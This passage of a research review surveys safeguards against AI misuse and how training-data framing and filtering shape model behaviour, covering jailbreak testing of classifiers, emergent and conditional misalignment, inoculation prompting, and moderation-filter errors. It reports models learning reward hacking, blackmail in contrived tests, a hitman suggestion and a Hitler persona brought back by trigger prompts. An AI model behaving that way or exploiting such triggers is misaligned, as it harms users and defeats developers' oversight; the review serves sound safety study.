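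Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the system's safeguards on a wide range of questions. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than there is for safe-completion training, because these testers were trying to defeat the safeguards. But the result doesn't show how many of the eight answers an attack could obtain, and someone planning a particular crime may need only one.

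### What better classifiers cannot fix

Some limits on classifiers apply however well they are built. Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that a harmful whole can consist of harmless parts. A classifier that judged every individual answer correctly would still approve each part, because each has legitimate uses.

This limit matters most for dual-use knowledge. Much of what goes into a dangerous procedure is ordinary chemistry or microbiology that a student is entitled to learn. Reading the whole conversation helps, as does the long-term account review that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But a developer sees only the requests made to its own service, and users may already know some parts of the procedure or find them in a library.

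Ball and colleagues prove that no efficient prompt filter can work for some models, but their proof depends on the filter being less capable than the model it guards. Developers want a filter to cost much less than the model, which usually makes it less capable too. They could make the filter as capable as the model, but the added expense would defeat much of the purpose of having a separate filter.

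Perez and Sharma's system checks all its traffic with a screen that uses little compute, so the theorem describes a real risk for such designs. Their linear probes may reduce that risk, since a probe uses the model's own processing of a prompt instead of analyzing the prompt independently. The hours of testing are better evidence about a particular product, though they cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

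### Deciding by who is asking

A trusted-user programme collects information about users in advance, so that the developer can answer the same request differently depending on who sends it. A specialist applies, the developer checks the applicant's identity and reasons, and the approved account receives answers that the developer withholds from ordinary users. The developer can record how the account is used and withdraw approval.

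Suppose 1,000 people send an identical question about laboratory work with a virus, and ten of them mean harm. A background check approves 95% of the honest people and 10% of the others. About 940 honest people and one dangerous person get a full answer, so the share of recipients who mean harm falls from one in 100 to roughly one in 940. About 50 honest people get nothing. These numbers are invented, and the 10% figure is the hardest to estimate, because a trained virologist with bad intentions would pass any check of qualifications.

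Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a full one, which goes further than relaxing the safeguards for approved accounts. When everyone uses the same unfiltered model, a member of the public who gets past the classifiers can reach everything the specialists can. With two models, that person can reach much less, apart from whatever they bring in the prompt. Gradient routing could in principle produce both versions from one training run. The developer has to guard the full model's parameters closely, since access rules wouldn't restrict anyone who stole a copy.

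Registration burdens people without institutional backing, such as amateurs, independent researchers and students at small colleges. It also works only when the legitimate users are few enough to check. People won't apply for a licence to learn which bathroom cleaners are dangerous to mix, so the public model has to include information about bleach and ammonia. For everyday hazards like this, the two-model proposal has no advantage over a single model.

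### What developers do now

Developers combine these methods. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers the risk that people outside governments will use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It identifies five current practices. Pretraining data filtering and training after pretraining change the model, while monitoring and access control apply once the model is in use. The fifth, evaluation before release, helps developers decide on what conditions to release a model and which other safeguards it needs.

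Filtering is thus one layer among several in current practice, and nobody in the industry seems to regard the whole set as finished. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an earlier overview for policymakers, Clifford judged that none of the available methods was wholly reliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists safety mechanisms that resist circumvention among the areas that need more work. Its brief on biological misuse adds that society needs its own protective measures alongside the technical ones.

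In November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, the clearest sign of how far output-level methods still have to go. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

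A more capable model can reveal more each time its filter makes a mistake, so an error rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for the next. The decision therefore does not show that the classifiers failed on the models they were built for. But Anthropic could pause only because it still controlled the models.

| Method | What it can take into account | What remains after release of the weights |
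|---|---|---|
| Data curation | The training text and its surroundings, but no request, answer or user | Knowledge left out stays out until someone trains it back in; anyone can use a marker |
| Behavioural training | The request, the conversation and the model's own answer, plus whatever users reveal about themselves | The trained behaviour comes with the download, but a little further training usually removes it |
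| Classifiers | The request and the answer in context, and in some systems the model's internal activity | Nothing that binds the user, who can run the model without them |
| Access rules | Identity, qualifications, stated purpose and the history of an account | Nothing, except that a public version trained on filtered data keeps its gaps |

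## Does a model learn the context a harmful text came in?

Developers who frame harmful training text as a warning or a lesson rely on the model to learn the frame along with the text, and those who insert harmfulness tags rely on it to learn what the tags mean. If models did this reliably, they would rarely produce such text outside the settings the developer wants, unless a user faked one of those settings.

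Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, because researchers can train copies of one model on identical answers and change only the reason given for them.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as the researchers expected.

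The researchers did not expect the model's answers to change on subjects unrelated to code. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. When a user complained about their husband, for example, the trained model suggested hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this spread from one bad behavior to harmful behavior in general "emergent misalignment."

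In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on this version did not produce similar misalignment. They therefore suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent as well as on what it writes. Someone who slips flawed code to an unsuspecting customer is probably malicious, unlike someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it.

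This is the best evidence that framing can matter, since the same answers led to very different models. The misalignment doesn't depend on earlier behavioural training, since Betley and colleagues also produced it in a base model. In that experiment they compared only secure and insecure code, not the teaching version.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that, on coding tasks, models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. The teaching frame prevented broader malicious behavior, but it would not have let a developer restrict vulnerable code to teachers.

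### The classroom as a trigger

The standard questions don't mention teaching, so they could not show whether a model had learned to behave badly in a classroom setting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by training GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset seven times. On the standard questions, misalignment was again near zero. They then wrapped each question in a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, that the answer would contain no intentional errors and that the purpose was legitimate. The average misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the increase.

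The rate varied widely between questions. In a later run of the experiment, it was 8.0% overall with the note, but 30.4% for a question about gender roles. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%. Tan and colleagues had already seen a small amount of misalignment when they told teaching-trained models that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class.

GPT-4.1 had therefore learned something about the context. It seems to have learned, in part, to behave badly when someone mentions a class, whereas the developer would want it to learn that flawed code is acceptable when a teacher asks for it. The bad behavior hurts the permitted use most, because teachers are most likely to mention a class.

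Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the context of the bad training data. They suggest that a model can fit such data either by changing how it behaves everywhere or by tying the bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. A harmless reason in the prompt reduces the general change but can leave the prompt-dependent one.

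### Dilution and later harmless training

A curator rarely deals with a corpus that is entirely bad. To see whether harmless text weakens the effect, Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about making money in the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned. When the question came from a user bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

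The researchers also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the model to format its answers as Python strings, which are pieces of text inside a program, to evoke the training data without mentioning security.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, answers as Python strings | GPT-4.1, answers as Python strings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

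Without the formatting request, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When the prompt resembled the insecure code, cutting that code's share of the data from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o. Wolf and colleagues' theorem predicts something similar, since making a bad component rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to bring it out.

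Training on harmless data after the bad data reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues further trained GPT-4o models, previously fine-tuned only on insecure code, on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python formatting. The rate with the formatting was still about ten times the rate without it, but a small fraction of the rate after mixed training.

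These results are a warning about testing as much as about curation. A developer who did not know about the poisoned fish recipes would have no reason to ask the model about fishing trips, so the model would pass the developer's tests.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned the teaching result into a general method called inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model with prompts that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered ordinary prompts in English.

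The training objective may explain why this works. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary English prompt. The loss, −log P, is about 6.9, so training changes the model a good deal. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training changes the model much less. Tan and colleagues offer the same explanation, that the instruction makes the trait less surprising.

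For insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated misalignment on the standard questions. A similar prompt with no reference to flawed code had no effect, and calling the model "evil" worked less well than calling it "malicious". *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a companion paper with the same main title, reports that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings.

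Models can also use a meaning they have only just learned. Tan and colleagues first trained a small open model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers after that prompt, and the prompt worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well. A curator could in principle teach a model what a marker means and then rely on that meaning, though these results suggest success would vary.

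A model can still show the trait after inoculation. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back by telling the model that it was evil and, more surprisingly, by telling it "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated models with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

Their most extreme case used 90 harmless-looking questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 shared an unusual formatting instruction, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, a model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that formatting. The researchers then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In most runs, the models almost never called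 themselves Hitler when a prompt lacked that line, but with it they did so nearly every time.

The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the Hitler persona, in up to 90% of answers in some runs and none in others. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. With a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only very similar prompts had any effect. The wording of an inoculation prompt can therefore determine whether the model limits the behavior to that context, and nobody has a dependable way to choose the wording in advance.

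### Meaning or mere wording

If a model ties a trait to a particular string of words, it will show less of the trait whenever those words are missing, regardless of what the words mean. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tests how much of inoculation's success comes from this. It repeats and extends seven experiments with small open models, adding irrelevant prompts to the training data, such as a statement about honey or the planet Venus. In most of the experiments, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of the learned traits, and a few did so about as well as a real inoculation prompt.

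Fixed inoculation prompts also suppressed traits the researchers wanted to keep. When they trained a model to answer in French while inoculating it against playfulness, it learned less of both. They then replaced the single prompt with thousands of rephrasings so the model could not rely on exact words. This brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. But in most other experiments, the rephrasings also brought back much of the unwanted trait, and for insecure code they completely removed the benefit of inoculation.

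The post finds that when inoculation goes well, its effect still comes mostly from the prompt's meaning, though the evidence is thin in places, with only one training run per data point. Even so, the post weakens the teaching control as evidence that framing matters. Betley and colleagues trained on requests that mentioned a legitimate purpose and tested on questions that didn't, so part of the apparent safety may come from that mismatch. But the teaching requests were worded in many different ways, which should have made a simple association with one phrase less likely.

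*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests something closer to how a curator would use a marker. It adds a new token, meaning something like "quarantine", to the prompts that accompany unsafe training. On test questions similar to the training data, the resulting model had a misalignment score of 0.21 with the default prompt and 0.51 with the token in the prompt. Cues about a sandbox and a simulation raised the score to 0.38 and 0.43. Prompts that negated the instruction often had the same effect, so the model seemed to respond more to the token than to the meaning of the sentence containing it.

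Synonyms are a problem for the plan of preventing users from entering a marker. A company can delete a special token from users' input, but it can't delete every ordinary word with a similar meaning. In this experiment, such words often triggered the misaligned behaviour too, though the strength of the effect varied between training runs.

A possible remedy is to train the model on examples of what does not count as the marker. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), examples that contain the unwanted trait keep the inoculation prompt, while clean examples follow neutral prompts, unrelated statements and two kinds of negation. The training data therefore includes good behaviour after prompts that resemble the marker or deny it. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the trait back. The developer must know which examples are clean, so the method depends on accurate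 labels, as filtering does.

### Training on the model's own answers

Framing worked best when the model was trained on answers it had written itself (on-policy training). The insecure code in the teaching dataset came from Claude. Dubiński and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure answers to the same requests, then trained it on those. With the classroom note, misalignment fell from 8.0% to zero. It fell from 7.3% to 0.05% in a second version of the experiment, and from 11.6% to zero in a third, about bad security advice.

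The teaching requests were still necessary, because when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own insecure code without them, 28.7% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Together, these results are the strongest evidence in the literature that a stated purpose can carry over into a model's behaviour.

Not every model benefited. In another test, the researchers trained models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. They then put the same prompt before the standard questions.

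| Model trained | Misaligned after training on another model's answers | Misaligned after training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Surprise again seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers collected false answers from five models and sorted them into five groups, from most to least probable according to the model being trained. After DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on the most probable group, 0.2% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. After it trained on the fourth group, the rate was 8.7%. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with its rate rising from 2.7% to 15.8%. If a prompt fully accounts for an answer, associating the prompt with anything worse would do little to improve the model's predictions.

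Written reasoning can supply some of the missing explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false answers from Qwen3-32B, with and without the reasoning Qwen produced before answering. That reasoning might include, for example, a statement that the user wants an incorrect answer. Including the reasoning lowered the rate of misalignment after the inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. When they reversed the roles of the two models, reasoning did not help, and the rate was 17.0%.

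These two conditions may explain why inoculation works better in practice than in many experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production reinforcement learning setting, where a model reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. However, Anthropic did not restore the inoculation prompt in those tests, so its figures don't measure how the models behave when something resembling the prompt appears.

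A curator of pretraining data has neither advantage by default, because other people wrote the web pages and few of the pages include an explanation of why they contain what they do. Having a language model rewrite the corpus, as Maini and colleagues did, might make the text easier for a similar model to predict, but the experiments on this all concern fine-tuning.

### Text that only describes bad behaviour

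In the experiments so far, the training data show an assistant misbehaving, but much of the text a curator has to judge only describes misbehaviour. Describing misbehaviour seems different from demonstrating it, and a model that distinguished the two would learn about misbehaviour without imitating it.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this but contained no examples of it. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

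In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of text about AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

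A text classed as "discussion" can therefore still affect a model's behaviour. A model that will act as an AI assistant can take statements about AI assistants as evidence of how to act. AI behaviour is unusual in this respect, because a page about poisonings describes criminals, and the model has less reason to treat it as a description of itself. The results count against the idea that describing a tendency disapprovingly will stop a model from acquiring it, but they suggest that adding good examples can work.

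### Why removing examples often leaves the trait

If framing fails to contain a bad tendency, a developer might remove the examples that show it. This seems especially promising for supervised fine-tuning because its datasets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning.

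In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested data filtering on seven behaviors of Olmo 3, including using bold type and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their likely influence on each behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained words close to "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make such wording less common in the model's responses. Even deleting every bold marker from the training text did not change how often the model used bold type.

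The scoring methods could find bad data. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, a language model acting as judge identified 97% of the bad examples. Removing what it flagged cut misalignment from 18.7% to zero. So filtering can remove a tendency that comes from one narrow source. But training on coding problems alone brought out most of Olmo's habits, so they seem to have been part of a general assistant character that it had acquired before fine-tuning. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which did not appear after training on code and which filtering did reduce.

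In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* set out seven possible explanations and tested several on Gemini 3 Flash. The tests covered three traits: doubting that the year was 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when users repeatedly said the model was wrong. They used 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and varied only the "teacher", the model that wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when other companies' models were.

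The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked out 540 where an answer involved roleplay. They compared two changes to the training data:

- When they kept these prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with those from Olmo's data, the trait disappeared.
- When they dropped the prompts and left all of Gemini's other answers in place, almost nothing changed.

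Dropping the prompts leaves the model with no guidance on dates or roleplay, so it apparently infers how to respond from the rest of Gemini's answers. A replacement answer shows it what to do instead. The team is unsure whether the model infers a whole character from the remaining answers or generalises from milder examples that the filter missed. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but hardly varied with the choice of teacher.

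One hypothesis is that a model can pass a trait to another model through training data that doesn't mention the trait. Anthropic has described experiments in which a model that had a preference for a particular animal generated sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal, even after researchers had filtered out every explicit reference to it. Both models in those experiments started as the same model. Google DeepMind considers this an unlikely explanation for its own results because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start as the same model.

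For tendencies, replacing bad examples with rewritten ones is often more effective than filtering them out, as it was with Maini and colleagues' web pages. However, writing new answers for a chatbot counts as behavioural training.

### Tendencies and facts

The eight standard questions test whether a model volunteers something malicious when the user has not asked for it. In the case of the bleach reaction, the user asks for a fact and the model supplies it. A model could pass every test in these experiments and still tell the angry flatmate which cleaners to combine, because a truthful answer does not count as misaligned in those tests.

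Insecure code is the closest thing to dual-use knowledge in this research, and the teaching frame did not stop the model from giving it to people who hadn't asked for it. This suggests that a model can learn content from framed examples and produce it without the frame. But in all of those examples an assistant supplied the code, so the model was learning to supply it. A warning on a web page contains no assistant and no request. A model might connect a harmful fact in that warning to its context more closely or less closely than it does in fine-tuning, and we can't tell which from the fine-tuning results.

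Li and colleagues trained models on text about an invented world of drugs and side effects. Rewriting the dangerous sentences as warnings still left the models open to attack. This is some evidence that models can learn dangerous facts from warnings, but the models were tiny and had also received refusal training, so the result doesn't isolate what they learned from the warnings.

A direct test would be to pretrain one model on facts that appear only in warnings and another on the same facts stated plainly. Before any behavioural training, researchers would prompt both models with the opening of a warning label, a neutral question and an openly hostile request. If the two models answered the neutral question equally often, the framing would not have restricted the facts. If the first model stated them only after a warning label, framing would stop careless and impulsive people, but not anyone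 willing to write a fake label.

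## What does removal cost the permitted uses?

A developer who doubts that framing harmful text will limit its effects can remove the text instead, but this may make the model less useful to people with a legitimate need for that text. A moderator's assistant may get worse at recognising abuse, and a biologist's may lack facts that appeared in the same documents as the hazardous material. The evidence on recognition comes mostly from work on abusive language, while the evidence on lost scientific knowledge comes from medicine and biology. Much of what companies know about this loss of knowledge is unpublished.

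### Recognising abuse after reading little of it

The worry about recognition goes back to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently curated corpora. To filter out toxic text, they scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and dropped those above a chosen score. The loosest filter kept 98% of a large web corpus and the strictest kept 61%. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and tested it on new examples.

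The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. An inverse filter, which dropped the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, gave the best results on every identification test. All the models received the same fine-tuning, and its labelled examples did not make up for what the filter had removed from pretraining. A platform that fine-tunes a filtered model for moderation would therefore start at a disadvantage.

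The loss was probably modest. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed all books, one of the most toxic sources in their second corpus. The model got 1.3% worse at identifying toxic text, while toxic generation fell by 6.2%.

Toxicity filtering also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest setting. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a filter for writing quality left only 46% of the same corpus and raised the average by 0.7%. Documents with high toxicity scores also tended to be better written than the rest. Books, for instance, contain careful prose along with swearing and erotic scenes.

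### Adding toxic text on purpose

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also help a developer suppress toxic output. Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by deliberately adding toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

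Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap, or "entanglement", of concept i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage them too. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, the overlap of rare features fell sharply as the researchers added examples of them.

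To look for a similar effect in the language models, Li and colleagues trained a probe (a small classifier) on the activity of each attention head, a component of the network, to sort 8,960 texts into toxic and harmless. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. But the model with 4chan text had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and steering works by shifting the activity of such heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

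The table compares a model trained on clean text with one trained on 10% 4chan text. It gives the toxicity of their output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
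| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either model. Strong steering harmed its general language ability more than the clean model's. But weak steering made it less toxic on these prompts than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage. The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again.

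The advantage depends on steering. Without it, an automated jailbreak succeeded against the two models 80% and 82% of the time. The model trained on 4chan text also had more training text in total. A comparison with a model trained on the same quantity of harmless forum posts instead would show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity itself.

### Refusing questions on an unfamiliar subject

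Contrary to what these results suggest, Rathi and Radford found that models trained with one kind of medical-text filter were easy to teach to handle medical questions. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to decline common consumer health questions in a single sentence while still answering ordinary requests. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

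Models pretrained with medical tokens removed refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. Models trained with loss masking, the other way of filtering tokens, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model pretrained on filtered documents generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which would make it useless as a general assistant.

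Rathi and Radford reconcile this with the toxicity findings by comparing what the model has to distinguish in each case. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whenever unfamiliar words appear. That shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because a model pretrained on polite text has still seen most of the words in an insult and has to judge whether they are being used abusively.

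The explanation would also account for the differences between the filters, though Rathi and Radford don't make this argument. Token removal keeps almost all medical words out of the model's input. Loss masking leaves them in the input, and document filtering leaves many of them scattered through the remaining pages. Both therefore make the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar less clear than token removal does.

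Rathi and Radford also found that a probe could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probing worked much less well in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one for the finer distinction between text about neurology and text about infectious disease.

That is a serious loss for a developer who wants to separate uses, because permitted and forbidden uses usually fall within the same subject. For example, if a filter had removed household chemistry from the training data, a post recommending mixing bleach with ammonia and a post warning against it would look equally unfamiliar to a moderator's assistant. The assistant could learn to flag all such posts or none, but it would have little basis for distinguishing between these two. The refusal experiment therefore shows that filtering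 can make it easier for a model to decline a whole subject, which helps only if the developer has given up on the permitted uses within it.

### Classifiers that flag the rebuttal

Recognition also matters before training begins, because the filter has to distinguish harmful documents from harmless ones. Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on counterspeech, meaning posts that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4, the best model in the study, flagged 8.9% of the rebuttals of hate as hateful and 10.2% of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation. Perspective API's toxicity score flagged 20% of the rebuttals of hate and missed 37% of the hateful posts, although the sample was small. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API to filter their corpora, and Li and colleagues used it to score their models' output.

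GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the rebuttals of misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that did not. Quotation marks are the clearest sign that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them, so one would hope they made errors less likely. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies to hatred of Jewish people but only 1.2% of the replies to hatred of women.

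If a curator used such a classifier as a filter, it would discard some of the text in which people repeat harmful words to object to them. A model pretrained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of the difference between abuse and criticism of abuse.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer rebuttals when Gligorić and colleagues gave it a definition of the use-mention distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. Its error rate on rebuttals fell to 1.6% for hate and 4.2% for misinformation, and it still caught 77.6% of the hateful posts, compared with 80% before. GPT-4 could therefore draw the distinction much better than its first answers suggested. However, running a large model with step-by-step reasoning over a whole pretraining corpus would be very expensive. The study also did not vary the models' pretraining data, so it doesn't show whether the same instructions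 would help a model pretrained on filtered text draw the distinction.

Later tests on other data found the same weakness. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services flagged too much counterspeech and too many slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. They also missed hate expressed indirectly, because they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", as evidence of hatred.

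In October 2026, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested five open systems in 11 languages (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences, which included harmless ones that resemble hate, such as rebuttals and denials. The smallest of three recent moderation models flagged about two-thirds of the counterspeech. The following English results compare the two models from the same family with PolyGuard, a moderation model from another group.

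| Moderation model | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Indirect hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds, so greater ability helps. It helped much less in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, where all three models were little better than chance at telling hate speech from text that resembles it. Sabadin and colleagues note that these models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so detecting hate speech differs from the task they were built for. All three researchers also have ties to a company that sells moderation software based on the approach they recommend. The test sentences differ from those Gligorić and colleagues used, so the results show that the problem persists but not whether it has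 become smaller since 2024.

### Whose text the filters remove

A filter's errors can also affect some of the people a corpus describes more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven common filters on five samples of web pages, each with about 128,000 mentions of named people. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

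| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
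| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more mentions of women than of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) conclude that harm filters make vulnerable groups more underrepresented. The overall shift for women is small, from 21.5% of mentions before filtering to 21.2% after applying the Shutterstock list, which removed more than any of the other four harm filters.

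The effect is larger for some kinds of people. Among the mentions of Western women that these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may be content to lose much of that text, but it presumably includes news reports, interviews and court cases as well as pornography.

Word lists can be crude filters. The terms that most often triggered removal under the HateBase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter that drops every sentence containing "slave" will drop sentences from histories of slavery, which use the word for legitimate reasons.

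The last two filters in the table select for good writing rather than safety, and they removed far more text than the others. They were also poor substitutes for a harm filter. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that their quality filters made models more likely to write toxic text.

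Choosing a harm filter also means choosing a definition of harm. The profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train any models on the filtered text, so they measured what the filters remove from the corpus but not how the removal affects what a model learns.

### How much science goes with the hazard

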